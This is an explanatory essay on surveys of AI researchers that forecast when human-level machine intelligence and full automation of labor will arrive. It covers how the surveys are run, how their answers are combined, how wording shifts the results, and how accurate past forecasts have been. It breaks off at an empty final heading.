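# Surveys of AI researchers on when human-level AI will arrive: what they are evidence for and how they are used

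## What do these surveys ask, and what dates have they produced?

Surveys of AI researchers ask when machines will be able to do everything that human workers do. The longest-running one is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Each wave produces two headline dates, one for when machines can do every task and one for when they can do every occupation. Each date is the year in which the respondents' combined forecast reaches a 50% chance. Between the first wave and the latest, the date for tasks moved from 2061 to 2042, and the date for occupations moved from 2136 to 2098.

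Before the ESPAI, Müller and Bostrom polled researchers in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" around 2040 to 2050, rising to 90% by 2075. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues received survey responses from 524 researchers who had published at either of two conferences that the ESPAI also draws on.

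*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how the ESPAI works and covers the 2022 and 2023 waves. It appeared in a journal in October 2025, nearly two years after a preprint with the same title (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

### Who gets an invitation

The ESPAI is open only to researchers its organisers invite, whom they find through the author lists of selected conferences and journals. In 2022 they used two machine-learning conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and invited a random half of the previous year's authors because they had agreed to split the addresses with another survey. In 2023 they added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. One paper at any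 of the six in the previous year was enough for an invitation, regardless of the researcher's forecasting record.

For 2023 this meant about 21,800 names. The organisers found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least part of the survey, a response rate of 15%. For comparison, Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for mailings to more than 20,000 people was about 10%.

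To stop people with strong views from selecting themselves, the organisers keep the invitation vague and pay respondents. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, the 2023 e-mail gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In a pilot, the organisers offered $50 to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, and the organisers then extended the offer to everyone. These steps don't guarantee a fair sample of the field, but they make the design much more careful than that of an online poll passed from friend to friend.

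The questionnaire also covers 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and the possible effects of advanced AI on society. Software randomly selects which questions each person sees, so most questions reach between 5% and 50% of respondents. Claims that 2,778 researchers predicted a date therefore overstate the number. In 2023 the combined forecast for "every task" used 1,714 people's answers, and 774 people got the question about "every occupation".

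### Every task, every occupation

The event with the earlier date is high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. According to the questionnaire, it arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to disregard anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider only whether machines could do the tasks ("Think feasibility, not adoption"). They are also asked to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their forecasts exclude the possibility of a world war or a collapse of research funding.

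This is a demanding standard. "Every task" includes plumbing and surgery as well as programming, and the machine has to do the work more cheaply as well as better. An AI system that excelled at all desk work but could not wire a house would not count. People often treat HLMI as another name for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, but HLMI is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI.

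The other event is full automation of labor, or FAOL. An occupation becomes "fully automatable" when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, with the same exception for jobs where being human is itself an advantage and the same instruction about feasibility. FAOL arrives when machines could be built to do this for all occupations, even if nobody has lost a job.

Before dating FAOL, respondents give dates for the automation of four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to be automated, and give a date for that too. People who get the HLMI question do not answer these preliminary questions, but only they see the instruction about undisrupted science. As defined, the two events are nearly the same, since occupations are made of tasks, yet the FAOL date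 has been more than half a century later in every wave.

### Two ways of asking for a date

The organisers ask for forecasts in two ways and randomly assign each respondent one form to use throughout. Half get the fixed-probabilities question, where they are asked in how many years there will be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half get the fixed-years question, where they are asked how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. For most other milestones, the last figure is 50 years. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier wave, and the organisers have kept it so that the waves stay comparable.

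With either form, the respondent gives three pairs, each a number of years and a probability. The fixed-years form produces later dates, though the choice of form would make no difference if everyone had a clear forecast in mind. The published headline dates combine answers to both forms.

### From three pairs to one year

Three pairs per person, times 1,714 people, is not yet a date. Grace and colleagues get to one in two steps.

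They first fit a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, giving a probability for every future year. The curve is a gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for waiting times. It has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, and its density at *t* years from now is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ). A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't match three points exactly, so they choose the *k* and *θ* that minimize the sum of the squared errors in probability.

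Then they average the curves. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that HLMI has arrived by year *t*, F₂(t) the second person's, and so on up to *n* people, the combined forecast is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5. Notice what gets averaged here. It is the probabilities for a given year, and not the years that people named. This is why the headline date need not match what the middle respondent thinks.

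A made-up case with three respondents shows how the two can differ. A gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 1.5 years, a 50% chance within 10 and a 90% chance within 33. For the same probabilities, B answers 3, 20 and 66 years, and C answers 30, 200 and 664. (These answers roughly fit gamma curves with *k* = 1, for which the chance by year *t* is 1 − 2^(−t/m), where *m* is the respondent's 50% point.) The middle respondent is B, whose 50% point is 20 years away.

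After 20 years, A's curve is at 75%, B's is at 50% and C's is at 7%. The average is 44%, so the combined forecast is still below 50%. It reaches 50% after about 25 and a half years, when A is at 83%, B at 59% and C at 8%. The headline date is therefore more than five years later than that of B, the middle respondent.

The average can also cross 50% before the middle respondent's date. If C is only a little slower than B, with a 50% point of 25 years, the average crosses 50% after about 17 years. If C instead answers "never", C's curve stays at zero, so only A and B raise the average, and it takes 29 years to reach 50%. B's answers are the same in all of these versions, and the middle respondent's date stays at 20 years.

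Some respondents answer "never" or "infinity". In 2023 the organisers entered such answers as 100,000,000 years; in 2022 they used the largest number that any other respondent gave. They also discard incomplete answers and impossible ones, such as those that give an event a lower chance of having happened by a later year than by an earlier one. In 2023 they discarded a little over 1,300 of the 17,793 answers about milestones for these reasons, so the cleaning matters less than the averaging.

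### The four waves

The table gives both dates for each wave. The dates for the first three waves come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the fourth come from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

| Wave | Fielded | Published | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 2017; journal 2018 | 352 | above 15% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 4 August 2022; journal October 2025 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
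| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | January 2024; journal October 2025 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | September 2026 | 1,580 analysed, of 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2022 survey's date is sometimes given as 2059 instead of 2060. Grace (2022), the post that first reported the results, gave 37 years until a 50% chance of HLMI, which implies 2059. The later journal paper gives the same 37 years but the year 2060. The difference is unimportant and probably due to rounding, since a forecast of 37 years and some months, made in the summer of 2022, can fall in either year.

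A bigger mistake is to confuse the forecast date with the number of years until that date. HLMI was forecast to be 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in the 2024 wave. Portfolio reports the forecasts this way, which makes the change look enormous. But eight of the 27 years' difference had simply passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved by 19 years, from 2061 to 2042. The same confusion exaggerates the change between 2016 and 2022. Grace described the 2022 forecast as about eight years shorter than the 2016 one, which is true of the number of years remaining, but the date had hardly moved.

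Almost all of the change in the HLMI date came after the 2022 survey, and most of it came between summer 2022 and October 2023, when the date moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT was launched in that period, and two widely publicised open letters about AI risk appeared. The change looks like a real shift in what this population was willing to say, rather than a result of the organisers expanding the survey from two venues to six. The 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original conferences, held very similar opinions to the full sample. The change was also statistically significant (p = .0001) among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities form.

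The FAOL date has fluctuated more than the HLMI date. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023 and another 18 years earlier by the last wave. Overall, it has moved 38 years earlier since the first wave, twice as far as the HLMI date, but it is still at the end of the century.

A headline date is also only one point on a long curve. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast for HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a later reanalysis of the same data, gives more of the curve under the original method, with HLMI reaching 20% by 2031 and 80% only by 2110. The forecast for FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Averaging produces long tails like these when some respondents are like C.

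The reanalysis also offers an alternative method, which pools the HLMI and FAOL answers, fits more flexible curves than the gamma family, and takes the median across respondents instead of the mean. (In the made-up case above, a median would have given B's 20 years every time.) This gives a 50% date of 2073, 26 years later than the published paper's 2047, from the same questionnaires. Much of the gap must come from including the late FAOL answers, which is a decision about what the question was rather than about statistics, so it would be wrong to read 2073 as a correction of 2047. But any single date depends on the method chosen to combine the answers.

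### The December 2024 wave

AI Impacts collected answers for the latest wave in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,778 respondents it lists for its own 2023 wave.

Portfolio reports that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. They received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The response rate was 10%, down from 15% the year before. Part of the fall comes from a difference in calculation, because the 15% excludes addresses that bounced, but the rate for all addresses on the 2023 list was still 14%.

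The organisers caution that this wave probably under-represents researchers at the frontier companies, the firms that build the most capable models, because those firms have published less and less at the venues where the survey finds its participants. Someone who spent 2023 training a leading model and published nothing about it would not have received the e-mail. The organisers do not say which way the dates would move if such people were in the sample.

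## Do the answers express settled beliefs?

Small changes in the question move researchers' answers by decades, and one change puts the two headline dates in an order that makes no sense. If researchers already had a date in mind when they opened the questionnaire, such changes would make little difference.

### An impossible order

Suppose machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks. A surgeon examines patients, reads scans, cuts, stitches and decides when to stop, and if machines do each of those things better, they can do the surgeon's job. The same goes for every other occupation, so by the time HLMI arrives, FAOL must have arrived too. It could come earlier, because some tasks are nobody's job and machines might master those last, but it can't come later. In terms of probabilities, for any year *t*,

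P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*)

The combined forecasts break this rule in every wave. The FAOL date was 75 years after the HLMI date in 2016, 104 years after it in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in the December 2024 wave. The smaller recent gaps don't show growing consistency, because both events are now forecast to arrive sooner and the mismatch has grown relative to the time until they arrive. FAOL was less than three times as far away as HLMI in 2016 and has been roughly four times as far away since.

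Each respondent dates only one of the two events, so no individual contradicts themselves. But respondents are assigned at random, so the two groups should hold much the same opinions, and with hundreds of people in each group in 2023, chance can't explain a gap of 69 years.

Katja Grace pointed out the problem when the first results appeared, in *Some survey results!* (2017), which gives the median answer to each question without curve-fitting. When the organisers asked for the year with a 50% chance, the median answer was 40 years away for HLMI and 90 years away for FAOL. When they asked for the chance within twenty years, the median was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, which Grace describes as a difference of "a factor of a thousand". That description is slightly dramatic, because someone who writes 0.01% probably just means "no", but "no" is still a different answer from "one chance in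 ten".

Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts gives the same kind of figures for 2023, so the two waves can be compared. All the figures are medians.

| What the organisers asked for | HLMI, 2016 | FAOL, 2016 | HLMI, 2023 | FAOL, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 | 50 | 100 |
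| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | not asked | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 3% | not asked | 10% |

In 2023, the median respondent among those who gave years for HLMI expected a 90% chance of it within 50 years, while the median among those who gave chances for FAOL was 10% over the same period. Both groups were random samples of the same profession, answering in the same month.

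### Asking for a year or asking for a chance

The table also contains a conflict unrelated to tasks and occupations. In 2016 the median respondent to the fixed-probabilities question put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away. Respondents to the fixed-years question, asked for the chance within 40 years, gave a median of 30%. The 2023 medians conflicted in the same way, with a 50% chance 20 years away on the first question but a 30% chance within 20 years on the second.

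The combined forecasts differ by just as much. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years with the fixed-probabilities form and after 34 years with the fixed-years form, or about 2040 against 2057. The published 2047 lies between them. That difference of 17 years is larger than the much-reported fall of 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 waves. (The fall still looks real, because even the 34 years was shorter than the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast.)

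The definition of HLMI can't explain this effect, because both halves of the sample read the same one. The effect doesn't depend on the event being strange either, since it also appears in AI Impacts' reanalysis of the answers about retail salespeople, whose job everyone understands. About 85% of the people asked for a year thought the chance would reach 50% by 2043. If the other half of the sample had thought the same way, nearly all of them would have given 2043 a chance of 50% or more, but their median answer was only 50%.

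The effect isn't peculiar to AI researchers. Grace reports that the organisers had already seen it on most of these questions when they tried them on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Its cause is unclear. The fixed-probabilities form may contribute by implying that the chance will reach 90% some day. A sceptic has to write "never" to reject this, but can enter 0%, 0% and 5% in the fixed-years form. Respondents may also take the years printed in the question as a hint about which periods are worth considering.

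### Did the two groups understand different events?

The most charitable explanation for the late FAOL dates is that respondents thought they were being asked two different questions and gave a sensible answer to each. This could have happened in several ways.

Respondents may have thought of "tasks" as mental work and of "occupations" as including work with the hands. The 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues mentions this possibility, based on their experience with question testing, but the journal version leaves it out. If it were right, the delay would come from robotics. But the answers about single occupations count against it, because respondents expected surgery, which needs steady hands, to be automated much earlier than AI research, which is a desk job. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) breaks down the 2016 answers by where respondents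 took their first degree. Those who had studied in North America put HLMI 74 years away, the automation of surgeons 41 years away and the automation of AI researchers 124 years away. For those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30, 31 and 109. These are subgroups of a fairly small survey, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight.

Another possibility in the preprint is that respondents took FAOL to mean that employers have replaced everybody, as the name suggests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI Impacts Survey*, thinks this could account for the gap if people expect society to keep at least one job for humans. However, both groups were told in the questionnaire to disregard adoption, and the 2016 respondents expected truck driving to be automatable in little more than a decade, which leaves little time for delays from lawmakers, unions and fleet replacement.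 Some respondents surely missed the instruction, but this would explain most of the gap only if a majority missed it, and only on the last question.

A third reading, in which a task is something narrow and clearly specified, seems more promising. Summarizing a court case is a task in this sense. A lawyer's occupation also includes working out which cases matter, noticing that the client has asked for the wrong thing, and keeping track of a dispute over several years. Taken literally, "every task" covers all of that, but a person answering quickly may picture a long list of small assignments. Grace makes a related point about the 2016 results, which include "math research" as a task and "AI researcher" as an occupation. She warns readers not to conclude that AI research is harder than mathematics, because the difference in forecasts may come entirely from asking about a task in one case and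 an occupation in the other. If most respondents read "task" narrowly, the HLMI date is a sincere forecast of something easier than its definition describes, and FAOL is the better guide to when they expect machines to match people.

Then there is the assumption of undisrupted science, which only the HLMI question includes. If researchers expect a war or some other catastrophe to hold up their field, FAOL should indeed look later. The size of the gap makes it possible to check how gloomy they would have to be. In the 2023 data the chance of HLMI passes 50% in 2047, on the assumption of undisrupted science. According to AI Impacts' reanalysis, the chance of FAOL, without that assumption, is only 20% in 2051. Since FAOL can't come later than HLMI,

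P(FAOL by 2051) ≥ P(science undisrupted until 2051) × 50%

and if the left side is 20%, the chance of undisrupted science can be at most 40%. Respondents would have to think a major disruption by the middle of the century more likely than not, at 60% or above. It's hard to believe that thousands of people hold such a view and that it shows only in the absence of one clause. Most of the FAOL group probably never considered the matter.

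### Thinking about particular jobs first

Unlike the HLMI group, people who reach the FAOL question have just estimated when five particular jobs will become automatable, including one that they expect to be among the last. Someone who has just answered 80 years for judges, for example, can hardly say that all occupations will be automatable in 40.

If this is what pushes the dates apart, there are arguments for believing either group. Mowshowitz is sure that the HLMI date is what researchers think. He says the contrast "makes no sense" and would use the 2116 date only for comparison with other answers to the same wording. Otherwise, he argues, machines would spend decades doing AI research better and more cheaply than people while some human job remained out of their reach. That is a good argument against believing both dates, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. A single exception disproves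 a claim about *every* task or *every* occupation, so respondents should look for the hardest case before answering, and only the FAOL group has to do so. But a date for one difficult job can also act as an anchor, pulling later estimates towards it for no good reason.

The ESPAI can't show what causes the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates, because the organisers always change several things together. Everyone who gets the word "occupation" also gets the preparatory questions and doesn't get the instruction about undisrupted science. The organisers could easily separate these by asking some people about FAOL straight away and others about HLMI after they have thought about surgeons and AI researchers. If the dates followed the preparatory questions, the wording of the definitions would not be the cause. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisers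 still found the gap unexplained in the latest wave, although they thought the different definitions and ways of asking might be part of it.

### Answers made up on the spot

None of these explanations accounts for the fixed-years effect, where the event, the definition and the preparation are the same. The obvious suspicion is that many respondents had no date in mind and gave one because they were asked to.

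Political scientists have long known about such answers. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Philip Converse (1964) used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, so many people changed sides, with so little pattern, that Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions and the rest answered more or less at random. He later called the second group's answers "non-attitudes".

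John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) offers a milder account. It argues that most people hold many half-formed and partly conflicting considerations, and that their answer is a rough average of those that happen to be on their mind. Earlier questions in the interview change which ones those are. This fits the FAOL block rather well. An AI researcher may believe both that progress is very fast and that her own job is full of things no machine is close to doing. A question about "every task" is more likely to bring the first belief to mind, while five questions about particular jobs bring up the second.

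Research on judgement gives a similar explanation for why asking for a year and asking for a probability produce different answers. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a modest win and one with a smaller chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the riskier one. People seem to focus on the amount of money when naming a price and on the odds when choosing. Psychologists call such preferences constructed, meaning that people form them when asked, partly in response to the form of the question. Researchers may well construct a date for HLMI in the same way.

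The ESPAI's respondents work on AI every day and are used to numbers, unlike Converse's, who were ordinary voters, many of whom paid little attention to politics. But researchers can know how to train a neural network without having worked out when machines will be able to do everything. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. Grace and colleagues cite this as evidence that people with an ideological stake in the subject did not flood the survey, and it does support that. It also means that more than nine in ten were estimating a date for something they had not studied closely, in a questionnaire that takes about 15 minutes.

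### The case for averaging over wordings

The organisers have been open about this. In its public summary of the 2023 results, AI Impacts states that the HLMI and FAOL questions "got very different answers". The first weakness of the survey listed in its FAQ is that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable". The journal paper treats the framing effects as evidence that even the combined answers to any particular question are not an accurate guide.

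In the AI Impacts FAQ, the organisers reply that such sensitivity to wording "is not uncommon" and that they mitigate it by asking in several ways. They also test new questions by having people talk through their answers aloud. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the ESPAI is unusually careless, because a survey with only one wording would suffer from the same effects without revealing them.

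Grace and colleagues give equal weight to answers from the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions, for reasons they explained in the 2016 paper. The two forms are logically equivalent, but respondents don't treat them that way, and earlier research gives no clear guidance on which produces more accurate forecasts. Averaging them doesn't necessarily make the dates more accurate.

Suppose respondents do have an underlying opinion, and that the fixed-probabilities form shifts it by *a* years and the fixed-years form by *b*. The average is then off by roughly (*a* + *b*)/2. The errors cancel only if the shifts are equal and opposite, and there is no evidence that they are. In the 2023 survey, the two forms gave 17 and 34 years, and the combined figure was 24. That is seven years too late if respondents really think 17, and ten years too early if they really think 34. If both forms shift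 answers in the same direction, what respondents really think lies outside the range between the two figures.

The average of the two wordings can't be further off than the worse one, so averaging is a sensible precaution when nobody knows which is worse. But the error is still there, and surveying more people won't shrink it. The combined date also depends on how the organisers divide the sample. If they had given the fixed-years form to two-thirds of respondents instead of half, the published date would have been later than 2047, even with no change in anyone's views. A reader who sees only "2047" can't know this. Reporting both 2040 and 2057, and explaining that the date depends on the wording, would be less convenient but more informative.

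The organisers also report HLMI and FAOL separately instead of averaging over the larger effect. Adamczewski objects in the AI Impacts reanalysis that this is inconsistent, because anyone who won't pool tasks and occupations when the answers differ shouldn't pool years and chances either. His own pooled date is the 2073 mentioned earlier. The objection works if the two questions describe the same event. But if respondents had different events in mind, a date halfway between them is a forecast of neither. Whether to pool therefore depends on why the answers differ, which has not been explained.

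### No view, or a vague one?

Adamczewski allows that "purists" might call expert opinion on when human-level AI will arrive "undefined or unstable". The evidence fits "unstable" much better than "undefined", which would mean that AI researchers have no opinion on the question.

The answers show patterns that would not appear if respondents had no view at all. Between 2016 and 2023, the median moved towards earlier arrival under all four combinations of wording, except where it was already 0% and stayed there. Among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities form, the change between the 2022 and 2023 waves was statistically significant for FAOL (p = .0052) as well as for HLMI. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates for both events than those who had studied in North America.

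Most ESPAI respondents probably have a rough belief about when human-level AI will arrive, but no particular year in mind. They are like a homeowner who has never asked a roofer but is sure that the roof will last beyond next winter and won't last forever. Depending on the wording of the question, the homeowner might sincerely answer 15 years or 30. Under every wording in 2023, the median respondent thought HLMI or FAOL less likely than not within ten years, and nearly every median had moved earlier since 2016. But whether respondents put the chance within twenty years closer to 2% or to 50% depends on which version of the questionnaire they received.

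## Are AI researchers good at forecasting AI?

A researcher could give the same date however the question is worded and still be wrong. Understanding a technology is a different skill from predicting when it will advance. An oncologist may know in detail how a tumour grows but have no special insight into when medicine will cure cancer, because that also depends on money, regulation and discoveries nobody has made.

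Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skill, or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. They still count researchers "among the best-positioned" people to make educated guesses, because they know the technology and have watched it develop. Both claims can be true, since even the best-positioned people may not be able to predict very far ahead.

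### When expert judgement becomes reliable

The standard account of when to trust experts is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made excellent decisions in seconds. They had expected to disagree, but both concluded that skilled judgement needs a regular environment and a proper chance to learn its regularities.

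An environment is regular, in their sense, if signs that people can observe have stable links to what happens next. A newborn with a developing infection shows early symptoms that experienced nurses can recognise before the blood test comes back positive. Share prices offer no such signs, because any public information that predicted the price would already have moved it. Where such signs exist, learning them takes long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

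Intelligence and training don't make up for the lack of either. Shanteau (1992) argues in *Competence in experts* that psychologists reached opposite conclusions about experts because they studied different kinds of task. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of his review, livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts showed real expertise, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at forecasting temperature than hail.

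Long-range AI forecasts meet neither condition well. HLMI has never existed, so nobody has seen what the years before it look like. Some parts of AI follow trends. For example, models improve with more computing power, and a researcher can extend that curve by a few years. But nobody knows which point on the curve corresponds to machines that can do every task.

Feedback is even scarcer. A respondent who answered 2047 in the 2023 survey has to wait 24 years to find out whether that was right, while a weather forecaster finds out the next day. AI researchers get quick feedback at work, but on other things, such as whether a model trains properly or a result holds up. Kahneman and Klein warn that this combination leads to overconfidence, because success at short-term tasks makes professionals feel competent and the feedback on their long-term judgements is too "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous"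 to correct them.

Their account is about intuition, meaning judgements that come to mind without explicit calculation. It would apply less directly to someone who had spent a month building a model of AI progress, but ESPAI respondents answer quickly, so their answers are mostly intuitive.

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of experts in a similar position and reported it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, describes how the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock followed the results for almost 20 years. He scored the experts on calibration (whether events given a 70%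 chance happen about 70% of the time) and discrimination (whether an expert gives higher chances to events that happen than to events that don't).

Kahneman and Klein report that Tetlock's experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to the environment and consider the task "simply impossible". *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that uses Tetlock's data, gives a more favorable account of the experts and says that reviewers often exaggerated how badly they did. It still reports that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and that they struggled to beat simple extrapolation from past rates when forecasting changes of leader.

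The same paper notes that Tetlock's study mainly used questions that resolved within one, three or five years. Long-term political forecasts are therefore short by the standards of the ESPAI. But AI may be easier to forecast than politics in one respect, because technical progress accumulates, while an election can reverse the result of the previous one. Tetlock's result is a good reason to doubt that knowing a field makes people good at forecasting it, but it doesn't measure how well AI researchers forecast AI.

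### A comparison that went wrong

For a few years, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) seemed to measure how good experts are at forecasting AI. It compared 95 published predictions of when AI would arrive by how many years ahead each one placed it. The most common predictions were 15 to 25 years ahead. The experts contradicted one another considerably, and their predictions looked the same as those of non-experts and as old predictions that had already failed.

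The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to an error in how Armstrong and Sotala built and interpreted a spreadsheet, and both agreed with her. The main clue was that their public dataset didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. The correction removes the evidence that experts are no better than other people, but doesn't show that they are better. It doesn't affect the findings about disagreement among experts and the resemblance to failed predictions.

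The database is also an imperfect guide to surveys because the people in it chose to publish their predictions. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Surveys should suffer less from the second bias. When AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar groups, the surveys gave dates that were typically about one decade later, and up to two. Armstrong and Sotala had found a difference in the same direction, but AI Impacts gives their result little weight because all their survey data came from 1973 and most of the statements were much more recent.

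AI Impacts concludes that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but "still potentially fairly informative". It runs the ESPAI, so it isn't neutral about whether such predictions are worth collecting, but nobody disputes the spreadsheet error.

### Grading the milestones

The ESPAI forecasts for narrower tasks offer a more direct test, because AI has now done some of those tasks. In 2023, Alexander graded the 2016 wave's forecasts for 32 tasks in *Through a Glass Darkly*, using the median year in which respondents expected a 50% chance. The table shows some of these forecasts, with the 2022 respondents' dates for the same tasks.

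| Task | Median date, 2016 wave | Median date, 2022 wave | Achieved, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
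| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | mid-2021 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |

The 2016 respondents did well. Alexander counts six misses in each direction, so there was no consistent bias towards early or late dates. (The dates in his table seem to give eight late arrivals if a six-month delay counts as late, but this hardly affects the conclusion.) Only Angry Birds fell outside the range between the years respondents gave for a 10% and a 90% chance. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because the 90% year was still far off for many tasks, so they could not yet have counted as too late.

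The 2022 respondents did much worse. AI had achieved nine of the tasks by the time Alexander wrote, all earlier than the median forecast and eight before the year by which respondents had given even a 10% chance of success. Three of the nine had already been achieved when the survey went out. For instance, the program Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 thought this was still five years away.

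The organisers had kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought it had been achieved. Alexander considers whether this confused respondents, who might not expect a survey to ask about something that already existed. But respondents also gave dates that were too late for five other tasks that raised no such confusion. They had put these between four and ten years away, and ChatGPT achieved them a few months after the survey closed. One product launch accounts for all five, so these errors are not independent.

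Such grading is also partly subjective. Alexander counts speech transcription and building a 3D model from a video as achieved in his 2016 table but not in his 2022 table.

What happened between 2016 and 2022 to make the forecasts so much worse? Alexander's explanation is that respondents were choosing a distance that sounded reasonable, and that the distance changed little as time passed. Suppose people always answer "*d* years", whatever the year *s* in which someone asks. If the event happens in year *T*, the error is

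(*s* + *d*) − *T*

and it grows by one year for every year that passes between surveys. The same habit can look brilliant in 2016 and foolish in 2022. In fact, the median task moved three years later over the six years between the waves, halfway between a fixed date and a fixed distance. The medians from 2022 also look like round-number guesses. In Alexander's table, 16 of the 32 tasks are exactly five years away and another six are exactly ten.

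The 2016 respondents' dates were good, but it is hard to give them much credit, because they would have given rather similar dates if they had a habit of saying "five years" for moderately hard things.

### Two milestones from the 2023 wave

The forecast dates for most tasks in the 2023 wave haven't arrived yet, but later progress is relevant to two of them, both in mathematics. One is to prove new theorems worthy of a top journal, which the combined forecast put 22 years away, in about 2045. The other is to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. In Alexander's tables, the median date for the Putnam task had already moved from 2051 in the 2016 wave to 2027 in the 2022 wave, so respondents' forecasts didn't always stay the same number of years away.

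In July 2024, nine months after the 2023 survey, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, with help from a second program for geometry. Grace and colleagues mention the result as a sign that assessments of AI's mathematical ability quickly go out of date. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and outside mathematicians marked the solutions. But it took up to three days on some problems, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

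A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a newer model had reached a gold-medal score within the contestants' time limit. The Olympiad's graders confirmed DeepMind's score. OpenAI recruited former medallists to grade its model's answers, so its score deserves less weight.

These results make the date forecast in 2016 for the Putnam look far too late. They also make 2045 look late for publishable theorems, though less clearly, because the setter of an Olympiad problem already knows that it has a fairly short solution. A publishable theorem must be new and interesting, and nobody may know beforehand whether it is true.

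### Would better forecasters have done better?

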